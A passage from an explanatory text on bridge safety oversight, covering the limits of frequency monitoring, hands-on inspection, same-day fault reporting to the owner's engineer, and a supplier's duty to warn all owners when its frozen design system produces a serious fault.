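Measuring the frequency does not reveal every fault. A crack that reduces the overall stiffness by 1 percent lowers the frequency by only about 0.03 hertz, which temperature changes could easily hide. Inspectors therefore still have to look at the joints, bearings and bolts, measure corrosion, and check whether the supports have settled. If the bridge has a powered damper, they should also test its force limit and compare its software with the approved version.

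Anyone who finds a new crack, a vehicle strike, an unexplained movement or an unapproved change to software should tell the owner's engineer the same day. The engineer needs the authority to close the bridge without waiting for the supplier. The engineer should also record near misses and repairs, because these may show that an assumption in the safety case was wrong.

A frozen system that makes a mistake in one bridge design will probably repeat it in similar ones. The supplier should therefore keep a register of every structure that each version designed, and warn all their owners when one of them reports a serious fault. The Office for Nuclear Regulation notes that people often don't consider incidents elsewhere until a long-term review, and it wants them linked more directly to the current safety case. The contract should require the supplier to send these warnings for as long as the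 bridge stands, and to leave a sealed copy of the system with a third party in case the supplier goes out of business first.
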